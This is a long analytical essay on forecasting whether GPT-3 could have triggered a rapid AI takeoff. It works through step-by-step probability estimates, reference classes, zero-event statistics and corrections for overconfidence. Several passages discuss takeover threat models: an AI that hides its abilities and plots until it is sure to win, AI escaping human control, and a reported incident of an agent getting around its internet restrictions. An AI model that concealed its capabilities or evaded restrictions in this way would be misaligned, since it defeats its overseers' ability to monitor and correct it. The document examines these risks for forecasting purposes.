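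Such caution is reasonable because tests can miss what a model is able to do. GPT-3, for example, got much better at removing stray symbols from words once people put examples in the prompt. A capable AI might also hide its abilities. Yudkowsky described to Tallinn an AI that plans against its operators, realises they are watching and waits until it is almost certain to win, so people notice nothing until it acts. He gave better than even odds that an AI would plot openly before it learned to hide, which would provide some warning. If the strongest models could hide their abilities, the absence of warning signs from them would be less reassuring. This possibility matters little for GPT-3, because hiding such an ability for years would take more planning than GPT-3 showed any sign of.

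People also use the models differently. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, whereas developers train later models to follow instructions and pursue a task through many steps. Christiano distinguished between being smart enough to foom and wanting to, and GPT-3 met neither condition. On the other hand, developers now hold back their strongest models. In September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. If such precautions have prevented a takeoff, the fact that none has happened is weaker evidence about what the models could do. GPT-3 needed no such precautions, and people experimented with it freely for years.

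The record so far is least useful for predicting what comes next. On Christiano's schedule, AI output doubles once a year until AI takes over, and most of the takeoff happens in the following twelve months. A loop gain that is below 1 in 2026 could be above 1 in 2028. Reading D would then look much more probable, but reading A would not. If a 2028 model started a takeoff after years of weaker models had failed to start one, the edge would be far above GPT-3.

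The inference also can't be part of the estimate OpenAI should have made in 2020. At the end of May that year, GPT-3 was the largest language model of its type and could be compared only with weaker ones. That those models hadn't taken off was hardly evidence that GPT-3 wouldn't.

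## Building the estimate from steps and from past cases

A forecaster in May 2020 could estimate the probability of a takeoff by splitting it into steps and multiplying their probabilities, or by counting how often similar events had happened before. Both methods are common, but careless use of either can produce almost any estimate.

### Four steps to a takeoff

For reading A to come true, GPT-3 must be able to do most of the work of finding and designing improvements. Somebody must run it in a loop, with enough compute to test its ideas and train its successors. The loop gain must exceed 1, by enough that the chain produces a system better than people within twelve months. Finally, nobody must stop it. The probability of all four is

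P(ability) × P(loop, given ability) × P(gain, given ability and loop) × P(not stopped, given the other three)

The figures below are invented to show the method, and they are nobody's published estimate.

| Step, given the ones above it | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 has the research ability | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |
| Somebody runs it in a loop with enough compute | 10⁻² | 0.3 | 30 |
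| The loop gain exceeds 1 | 10⁻² | 0.1 | 10 |
| Nobody stops it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All four | 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 150,000 |

On ability, the optimist points to GPT-3's rambling long texts and short context window, while the pessimist points to its sudden jump in arithmetic and the fact that nobody had tested it on research. On the loop, the optimist points out that OpenAI thought retraining the model even once was too expensive. The pessimist thinks someone would have paid for it as soon as anyone saw the model produce good ideas. They disagree less about the last step. OpenAI could have switched the machines off, but might not have wanted to while its model kept getting better.

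Two people can reach very different overall estimates without either holding an extreme view. If one person's probability were 20 times the other's at each of four steps, which can easily happen when people guess at small probabilities, their overall estimates would differ by a factor of 160,000.

### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used this method to estimate the probability of a different event, that by 2043 AI would do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of such AI by that date at roughly 10 to 45 per cent.

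They gave 60 per cent to the invention of the necessary algorithms, 40 per cent to a way for AI to learn faster than people do, 16 per cent to a low enough running cost, 60 per cent to cheap and capable robots, and 46 per cent to a huge expansion of chip and power production. They gave between 70 and 95 per cent to each of five further steps, which require that regulation, caution by AI systems, war, pandemics and economic depression don't delay the result past 2043. The product of all ten probabilities is 0.4 per cent.

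Most of these figures look moderate, and ten steps at 58 per cent each would give about the same product. The lowest one, 16 per cent for running cost, depends heavily on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, which is at least a hundred thousand times the common guess of 10¹⁵. Even if that step were certain, the product would rise only to 2.5 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to substitute their own numbers, and say it is hard to get above 10 per cent. Doubling every software and hardware figure, up to a maximum of 100 per cent, and removing the delays from regulation and from AI itself gives about 14 per cent.

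They knew that multiplying ten uncertain probabilities almost guarantees a small result, so they asked whether their method was misleading. Their main defence was to apply it to 2100 instead of 2043. With more time, the cost step rises to 75 per cent and the production step to 99 per cent, and the product of all ten steps is 41 per cent. This is a good answer to the objection that the method can only produce tiny probabilities. It doesn't show that the 2043 figures are right, because someone could make the same mistake in both sets of estimates and notice it only in the set with smaller numbers.

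### The multiple-stage fallacy

The objection to this style of estimate is known as the multiple stage fallacy. In a famous example from August 2015, the American statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each. Six 50 per cent chances multiply to about 1.6 per cent. By late March, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 per cent.

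The 2 per cent may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer error is in the last two stages. A candidate who has won four contests he was expected to lose is probably much stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the fifth should be better than they first looked. Silver certainly knew that the later probabilities had to be conditional on the earlier ones, but Arbital suggests that people find it hard to change their minds far enough when they only imagine being surprised.

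The low estimate for GPT-3 has the same weakness. Its second step gives a one in a hundred chance that somebody would spend a lot of money running GPT-3 as a researcher. That is sensible for the GPT-3 of 2020, which showed no sign of being useful for research, but the step assumes a GPT-3 that can do research. Customers would be getting good answers to technical questions, and OpenAI would have good reason to try the model on its own work. An optimist who takes this into account might raise the last three figures to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. The total becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, 2,500 times the original estimate, although the optimist's opinion of GPT-3 has not changed.

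Some steps are so closely linked that they are nearly one step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the probability of the least likely step in such a group and setting the others to 100 per cent. Research ability and loop gain are a plausible pair, because the gain rises with the share of the research that AI does. Merging them raises the low estimate to 10⁻⁷ and the high one to 1.5 × 10⁻³. But merging them probably goes too far, because a GPT-3 that was good at research would still have needed months to train each successor. It could easily have had a gain above 1 and still missed the twelve-month limit.

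A list of steps can also leave out other ways to reach the same outcome. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but none took place because Trump already had enough delegates. For GPT-3, the most natural alternative is a model that starts as a poor researcher and finds one small improvement, which produces a slightly better researcher, and so on. This route is unlikely here, since a model that starts by doing a thousandth of the research would probably need decades to reach the share that reading A requires.

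Each route to takeoff has its own chain of steps, and the total probability is the sum across routes. Suppose the estimates leave out a route with a probability of 10⁻⁸. Including it raises the low estimate elevenfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, but barely changes the high estimate. Omissions therefore distort low estimates far more than high ones, which is one reason to correct very low figures for overconfidence.

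Finally, the estimate depends on how many steps the event is divided into. The pessimist gives the first step a probability of 1 per cent. That step could be split into five abilities: proposing changes, writing the code, designing a test, judging the result and planning the next training run. Someone reluctant to go below 10 per cent for any of these would give each 10 per cent and multiply them to get 10⁻⁵, a thousand times lower than before, without any new evidence about GPT-3. This multiplication ignores the correlation between the abilities, since a model that could write and test good training code could probably plan a run as well. Arbital adds that a reader who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to list more stages.

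Yudkowsky thinks the approach is doomed and recommends that nobody use it. One of his examples was an estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. The blogger who made the estimate, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He also saw only one serious route to revival, with the best alternative below 0.1 per cent, so every step on his list did have to succeed. He had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the total had been high enough.

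jefftk also pointed out that businesses use the method all the time. A company that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share who get through each page and multiplies. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. That is true, but the company can usually count the visitors. Nobody has counted how often a language model with research ability gets put into a loop, so the success of sales forecasts supports the arithmetic in the table above more than the numbers in it.

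The multiplication is correct because it follows a rule of probability. Some events do require every step, and reading A mostly does, because its definition requires AI to do the research and sets a time limit. The most useful precaution is to imagine that each step has already happened and been reported in the newspapers before estimating the probability of the next. If the optimist, after reading that GPT-3 was designing its own successors and that each was better than the last, would put the chance of somebody shutting it down below 90%, then the 0.1 in the last row is too low.

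### Choosing the past cases

A forecaster can also begin without a theory of how GPT-3 works, by finding a reference class (a set of past cases similar to the new one) and checking how often the event happened in it. Good forecasters often start from this base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. Most people are bad at judging probabilities near zero, and a base rate at least gives them a starting point.

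Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* applies this method to the risk that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. Its percentages don't carry over to a takeoff by GPT-3, because extinction is a different event and the study assumes a far more capable system. But they show how much an estimate depends on the choice of reference class. Each figure in this table is a weighted average of several estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years.

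| What superhuman AI is compared with | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| A newly arrived species with much greater abilities | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% |
| Other possible causes of extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

The estimated overall chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how Freitas-Groff weighted and combined the classes.

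Forecasters have nearly as much choice within a single class. About half of the species of very large animals died out in the period after humans spread across the world. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is that a newly intelligent species wipes out 50 per cent of very large animal species. But chimpanzees and gorillas are intelligent too, and they haven't wiped out any. The same extinctions give an average of 6.25 per cent over the eight species of great ape and 0.11 per cent over about 450 species of primate.

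Critics call this reference-class tennis because each side can keep answering with a new class. Freitas-Groff accepts that the criticism is informative but thinks the exercise is still worth doing. Some classes are more convincing than others, and the list shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. In this study, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more they worry about AI. Freitas-Groff gave that comparison the most weight but encouraged readers to adjust the results rather than treat them as final.

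One possible reference class for GPT-3 is technology that helps produce more of itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list several examples. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fueled them, yet British income per person never grew by more than 1 per cent a year in the eighteenth century. Computers helped engineers design better chips, but chips kept improving at about the usual rate. Printed books, electricity, cars and better crops also fed back into their own production without causing explosive growth. All of these technologies had a loop gain below 1.

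The six cases that did not lead to an explosion are somewhat reassuring, but someone who prefers Hanson's history can point to the few bursts that did change the growth rate of the whole economy, though all of them took much longer than twelve months. Another fair objection is that people worry about AI precisely because it might have ideas, which a steam engine can't.

### After thirty safe runs

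Suppose the two sides agree to compare GPT-3 only with earlier training runs of large language models, and suppose there have been thirty, all safe. The true number depends on what counts as large. Zero in 30 doesn't mean the risk is zero, just as a surgeon who has never lost a patient in thirty operations can still lose the next one.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of a simple formula for this situation at a time when many were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. If each case has the same independent risk p, the chance of n safe cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

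(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. For n = 30 it gives 3/30, or 10 per cent. If the risk per run were much higher than that, at least one of the thirty runs would probably have been unsafe, but the data don't rule out a smaller risk. With a risk of 1 per cent per run, all thirty runs would still be safe 74 per cent of the time. Thirty safe runs therefore favour a risk of one in a billion over a risk of 1 per cent by a factor of only about 1.35.

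Lowering the bound to the high estimate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ would take 20,000 safe runs. Lowering it to one in a million would take three million runs, or about 8,200 years at one run a day. Reaching the low estimate would take three billion. No company will ever have a safety record that long for large models.

The formula assumes that every case carries the same risk, so n should count only networks similar enough to GPT-3. Counting every neural network ever trained would make n large, but it would include the millions that students use to recognise handwritten digits. Those networks can't start a takeoff, so the fact that none has done so is not evidence about GPT-3. Deciding which networks are similar enough requires a view about what would make a network dangerous, which comes from knowing how networks work.

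How carefully people looked for past takeoffs also matters. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends two checks whenever a study reports no harm: how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. A rapid takeoff would be hard to miss unless the AI hid, so thoroughness of detection is less of a concern here than in medicine. But if a takeoff had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so anyone who looks at the record will find no such disaster, even if the risk was high.

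### From an upper bound to an estimate

Treating the 10 per cent upper bound as a best guess can do harm. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results, so the upper bound on the rate of false alarms was 3 in 13,000. With that rate, Bayes' rule gave a chance below 2 per cent that she had the disorder. With their best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3 per cent, so the bound that looked cautious had made the danger look smaller. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out another problem: when upper bounds are multiplied, the pessimism builds up beyond the 5 per cent level that each bound was meant to have. A forecaster therefore shouldn't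 use one for every step of a takeoff.

A best estimate requires a prior, which is a view of the risk held before seeing the safe cases. Statisticians have several priors meant to express ignorance, and these give very different estimates when the data contain no events. One treats every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and after thirty safe runs it gives the next run a risk of 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. A second, which Freitas-Groff uses for past inventions, gives 1/62, or 1.6 per cent. A third gives exactly zero. Winkler and colleagues note that all three are odd starting points for a rare event, because they are symmetric and so put half their weight on risks above 50 per cent.

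They recommend using what one already knows. Their main example is a new dye for X-ray patients, which caused no serious reactions in the first 167 people. The formula 3/n gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the risk of such a reaction, although the old dye's known rate was only 0.15 per cent. If doctors expect the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and are 95 per cent sure it is no more than five times as dangerous, their upper bound after the 167 patients falls to 0.11 per cent and their best estimate to 0.022 per cent. Most of that reassurance comes from what the doctors knew about the old dye.

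For GPT-3, practically all of the estimate has to come from prior knowledge. Suppose someone starts with a risk of one in a million per run, held as firmly as if they had seen one takeoff in a million runs. Thirty more safe runs would lower their estimate only to one in 1,000,030. Getting from the 1.6 per cent above to the high estimate requires other evidence that favours safety by a factor of about 110, and getting to the low estimate requires a factor of about 16 million.

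Only evidence about mechanism could have justified a figure like one in a billion. This includes what GPT-3 could and couldn't do, how it learned, how much a training run cost and how long one took. The safety record of earlier models could not have justified such a low figure. The optimist, who assigns 10⁻⁴ to research ability and small figures to the later steps, has to explain why the self-improvement loop would have failed.

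## Correcting an extreme probability for overconfidence

The optimist got one in a billion by multiplying four small probabilities. Each may be defensible, but people are seldom justified in being as certain as the product implies. The pessimist's 1.5 in ten thousand implies far less certainty, so an allowance for overconfidence should move the low estimate much more than the high one. How far the low estimate moves depends mostly on what probability the optimist would give if the argument behind it turned out to be wrong.

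### How often near-certain people are wrong

In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran a series of experiments on people who were virtually certain of their answers. In experiments of this type, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how likely they are to be right. The researchers then group the answers by stated confidence and count the errors in each group. Scott Alexander gives these round figures for true-or-false questions:

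| Stated chance of being wrong | Actual share wrong | Actual divided by stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15% | 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 50,000 |

The most certain people did make the fewest errors, so their confidence meant something, but it meant much less than they thought.

People do no better with ranges. When experimenters asked for a range with a 98 per cent chance of containing the number of entries in the Boston phone book, the true number fell outside it 40 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, imagines the leading expert on a planet-wrecking explosive that a strong enough radio signal could set off. The expert is 99 per cent confident that the signal would need more than 500 terawatts, and answers "Impossible" when asked about 10 terawatts. If experts' 99 per cent limits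 are often wrong, it would be unwise to test that answer by sending a 10-terawatt signal.

Disagreement can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows the truth. In a survey of about 1,400 LessWrong readers, about 80 were at least 99.9 per cent certain that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 per cent certain that none do. One group must be wrong, so these 250 people made at least 80 errors. If they had been well calibrated, we would expect at most 0.25.

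Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service show little or no overconfidence, probably because they quickly find out whether they were right. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on forecasts about takeoffs. But the trivia results don't give an exact correction for GPT-3, because overconfidence varies with the type of question, and forecasting what a particular machine will do is different from choosing between two answers to a trivia question.

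### A million statements

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Infinite Certainty*, suggests a way to grasp how strong such a claim is. Someone who is 99.9999 per cent confident is saying that they could make a million "equally fraught" statements and be wrong about once. Making one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day, they would need roughly a year. At the same pace, they would need three and a half days to make enough statements for an error rate of one in ten thousand, and about 950 years for one in a billion.

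Alexander applied the test to people who gave human-level AI at most a one in a million chance of arriving this century. He calculated that a million predictions would fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace*, and doubted that anyone could make that many predictions about future technology with only one mistake. People who say that something won't be invented have a bad record. For example, the astronomer Joseph de Lalande called a hot-air balloon impossible less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers flew one.

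The optimist's claim about GPT-3 is easier to defend than the claim Alexander attacked, because it concerns one existing program and a period that ends in 2021, rather than everything people might invent in a century. A billion forecasts that some existing program won't start a takeoff by the end of next year might well contain no errors, but most would be about programs like spreadsheets, for which the forecast is much safer than it is for GPT-3. A fair list would contain only programs that, like GPT-3, had recently surprised their makers with new abilities and hadn't been tested for the ability in question, and nobody could name even a hundred of those.

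Yudkowsky doubted that people could reach 99.99 per cent confidence even for statements like "53 is a prime number". He referred readers to Peter de Blanc's story about an online chat, told in a post also called *Infinite Certainty* (2008). One person agreed to pay the other $100 if 7 was not prime, then did the same for 11, 13 and a series of larger numbers. He refused at 27, 33, 39 and 49, but accepted 51, which is 3 × 17, and lost the money.

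The story shows that people get careless during a long list, not that he should have doubted 7. Anyone can check 53 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, because a composite number must have a prime factor no larger than its square root. Stuart Armstrong objected in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that people can't just think up a million equally certain statements, even when they are very sure of one. The test is therefore more useful for making people pause than for producing a number.

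Yudkowsky ran into the same difficulty. He said he would be more alarmed by a lottery device with a one in a million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva. This implies he put the LHC's chance of destroying the world below one in a million. Yet he did not think he could make a million statements as reliable as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He admitted the two answers were inconsistent and said he was not sure what to do about it.

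He also warned against using calibration studies selectively. In his experience, people who learn about them use them to dismiss an opponent's confidence but forget to apply them to their own. In the GPT-3 case, the pessimist can't use the studies against the optimist and then treat 1.5 in ten thousand as if it had been measured.

The historian Richard Carrier gave much more extreme probabilities in an interview about AI risk on LessWrong. He distinguished between badly made AI that causes deaths before people get it under control and AI powerful enough to stop people from taking its power away. He put the chance that the controllable kind causes human extinction below 10⁻²⁰. He also put the chance that the uncontrollable kind ever appears below 10⁻²⁰, but thought that if it did appear, it would have between a one in three and a two in three chance of killing everyone.

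One commenter called such figures "wildly overconfident". Another replied that the disagreement might come from Carrier's definitions. If controllable AI means AI that people defeat, it can hardly wipe them out. This reply defends the first figure but not the second, which is a prediction about what people will build. Carrier's reason was that AI depends on power stations and servers that people can shut down or bomb, and that any attempt to escape this dependence would be too obvious to succeed. That is a reasonable argument for a low probability, but it doesn't support a number like 10⁻²⁰. To justify that number under Yudkowsky's test, Carrier would have to talk for about 7,000 times the age of the universe and make only one mistake.

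### Allowing for a flawed argument

In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Alexander imagines an election model that gives the challenger a one in a billion chance of beating the incumbent. Even with no other information, he would give the challenger a much higher chance, because more than one programmer in a billion makes a mistake that ruins the result, and more than one website worker in a billion swaps the two candidates' figures when publishing them. If the challenger wins, such a mistake is a far better explanation than a one in a billion fluke.

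Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let p be the probability that the argument gives, e the chance that the argument is unsound, and q the probability of the event if it is unsound. Then

P = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the report is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that the report is flawed. If the report had put the chance at 10 per cent, the correction would have been too small to notice.

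Serious flaws are common enough for this to matter. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of flawed papers, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Doctors and nurses get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

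Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody then knew about. The predicted yield of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, was wrong because of a flawed model. The designers understood the physics but overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation error, because one team used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

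If calculation errors are independent of the other two, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

The calculation for GPT-3 multiplies four numbers, so it is unlikely to contain a mistake. The model could fail by leaving out a route to takeoff. The theory could fail if research ability appears at a sharp threshold and GPT-3 had crossed it without anyone noticing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the theory has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the model 1 per cent and the calculation 0.1 per cent. The argument then has about a 2 per cent chance of being unsound. An error rate of 1 per cent is therefore somewhat low for the optimist's argument, which nobody has reviewed.

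Physicists have faced this problem with particle accelerators. In 1999 a group of them studied the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the upper limit at 2 in a billion for each year of operation. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk.

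The argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth or other bodies, but people could only have observed this from a planet that survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and got an even lower limit of one in a trillion a year, which shows that a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

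The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave no probability in their analysis of whether the LHC might create a dangerous black hole, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance that such a figure is wrong must be vastly greater than the figure itself. The published analysis is more convincing because it gives three arguments. Black holes of this kind should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they lost their charge as well, the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars shows that the black holes would not consume the Earth quickly.

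Having several arguments can reduce e a great deal if their flaws are independent. The optimist has at least two: that GPT-3 was too unreliable to do research, and that even a good researcher would have struggled to train enough successors within twelve months. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, there is a 1 per cent chance that both are wrong. But a GPT-3 good enough to prove the first argument wrong might also have found improvements that needed no long training run. If the second argument has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong when the first is wrong, the chance that both are wrong rises to 5 per cent.

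### What happens to GPT-3's two estimates

Suppose the optimist and the pessimist each accept a 1 per cent chance that their argument is unsound. Suppose they also agree that a takeoff would then have a one in a thousand chance, so q is 10⁻³. The low estimate becomes

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The high estimate rises only from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The correction narrows the gap between the optimist and the pessimist from a factor of 150,000 to a factor of 16, without any new evidence about GPT-3.

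That result depends heavily on q. These are the results for other values, still with a 1 per cent chance of error:

| Chance of takeoff if the argument is unsound (q) | Corrected low estimate | Corrected high estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 150 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13,500 |

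If q is one in a million, most of the original gap remains. To stay within a factor of two of one in a billion, an optimist needs q to be at most about one in ten million. Few people would defend that figure, because it requires near-certainty that GPT-3 couldn't start a takeoff even after the main reason for believing so has failed.

Alexander's rule of thumb is that an argument you are 99 per cent sure is sound can reduce your probability by a factor of a hundred at most. The formula gives the same limit if q is your probability before you heard the argument. An optimist who started at one in a thousand therefore can't get below one in 100,000 with one such argument, however small the probability in its conclusion.

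Underestimating a tiny probability matters more than overestimating it. If the true chance is one in a trillion instead of one in a billion, the estimate is too high by less than one in a billion. But if the right figure is equally likely to be 10⁻¹² or 10⁻⁶, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 500 times the original estimate. By contrast, a 1 per cent chance of error can lower a pessimist's high estimate by at most 1 per cent, even if q is zero.

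The best way to choose q is to suppose that a particular step has failed and redo the rest of the estimate. If the optimist's figure for research ability, 10⁻⁴, turned out to have no basis, the optimist would accept the pessimist's 10⁻². The optimist's properly conditional figures for the other three steps were 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5, so q is 10⁻² × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The correction then gives the low estimate a floor of about 2.5 in a million. Both inputs to the correction are still guesses, though about something specific.

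Leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that e is zero, the one value that is certainly wrong. That answers the objection that the result is no better than the figure it replaces because e and q are invented. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint by pointing out that risk managers often have to rely on imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, because refusing to choose is also a choice.

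Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken and a report's estimate of one in a billion needs no correction, and a 10 per cent chance that the right answer is one in a million. The overall probability still rises to about one in ten million.

### Halving the log-odds

When a forecaster has only someone's probability and no argument to examine, they can use shrinkage, which makes the probability less extreme by a fixed rule. The simplest version multiplies the log-odds by a fraction k. With k = 1/2, the new odds are the square root of the old odds.

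The low estimate's log-odds go from −9 to −4.5, which is a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The high estimate's go from about −3.8 to −1.9, or about 1.2 × 10⁻². The ratio between the two estimates falls from 150,000 to about 380. Unlike the allowance for a flawed argument, this method raises both estimates a lot. The pessimist now gives GPT-3 more than a 1 per cent chance of starting a takeoff, eighty times the original estimate.

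The trivia experiments offer some evidence for choosing k. People who were 99 per cent sure (log-odds of 2) were right only 80 per cent of the time (log-odds of 0.6), which implies a k of 0.3. For people who claimed a one in a million chance of error, k was about 0.2. Halving the log-odds is therefore a smaller correction than the experiments suggest. But a k of 0.2 would raise the optimist's estimate to 1.6 per cent and the pessimist's to 15 per cent, and it is hard to believe that either of them should think GPT-3 was that dangerous.

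The trouble is the point towards which the rule shrinks. Multiplying log-odds by a fraction moves every probability towards 50 per cent. That makes sense for a true-or-false question, where a person who knows nothing has an even chance. A person who knows nothing about GPT-3 has no reason to give it an even chance of starting a takeoff within two years. We can write the rule with any starting point b:

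new log-odds = b + k × (old log-odds − b)

Here is what halving does with two different starting points:

| | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinkage | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 150,000 |
| Halfway towards even odds | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻² | 380 |
| Halfway towards one in a million | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 390 |

In the last row, the correction for overconfidence lowers the pessimist's estimate. The gap between the two people's estimates is almost the same in both cases because it depends on k. The level of the estimates depends on b, which has the same role as q in the other method. Shrinkage can bring two people's estimates closer together, but it doesn't establish which level is right.

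### A hundred million tickets

A blanket correction can fail badly. Suppose a lottery sells 100 million tickets and draws exactly one winner, so each ticket has a 10⁻⁸ chance of winning, or base-10 log-odds of about −8. Halving the log-odds raises each ticket's chance to about 10⁻⁴. The chances should add up to 1, but they now add up to about 10,000. Anyone who believed the corrected figures would pay far too much for a ticket.

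The formula for flawed arguments goes wrong in the same way if people choose q carelessly. With e at 1 per cent and q at one in a thousand, every ticket gets at least a one in 100,000 chance, and the chances add up to at least 1,000. The formula works with a sensible q. Alexander notes that the lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anybody else. So q, Bob's chance if the usual account of the lottery is wrong, is also one in 10⁸, and the correction leaves his overall chance unchanged.

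He adds an exception in a footnote. The commissioner might declare everyone a winner and divide the jackpot among all the tickets. If that counts as winning and has more than a one in a billion chance, most of Bob's chance in a billion-ticket lottery comes from it. The tickets' chances of winning can then add up to more than 1, because more than one ticket can win. Here too, people need to agree on the event before they correct its probability.

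Reasoning about unlikely disasters can fail in a similar way. If every argument for safety has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and disaster has a one in a thousand chance when the argument is wrong, then dropping a pencil has a one in 100,000 chance of destroying the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so keeping hold of it is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out. So q should be extremely small for a danger with no known mechanism, while a danger with a known mechanism deserves more caution.

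### When a tiny probability is justified

A tiny probability is often correct when an event is one of many alternatives, at most one of which can happen. Alexander compares this to a darts player trying to avoid the blue part of a target. Even a bad player can claim about a one in a million chance of hitting blue if it covers a millionth of the target, but only a superb player can claim that if it covers half. The alternatives must also be roughly equally likely. About 150 million Americans were eligible to be president in 2016, but it would have been silly to give Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance, since the parties and voters did not choose at random.

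Adding details to a story can also make it extremely improbable. Suppose a pessimist gives GPT-3 a one in ten thousand chance of starting a takeoff during an eighteen-month period. The period contains about 790,000 minutes. If the takeoff is equally likely to start in any of them, the chance that it starts in one particular minute is about one in eight billion. The pessimist can state that number without being overconfident. Raising it to one in 100,000 on the grounds that people are bad at estimating tiny probabilities would be a mistake, because the expected number of takeoffs over the whole period would then be nearly eight.

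This does not justify the optimist's one in a billion, because that estimate covers a takeoff at any time in the period and by any route that fits the definition. Any such takeoff needs all four steps, so they don't make the event more specific, even though they look like added details.

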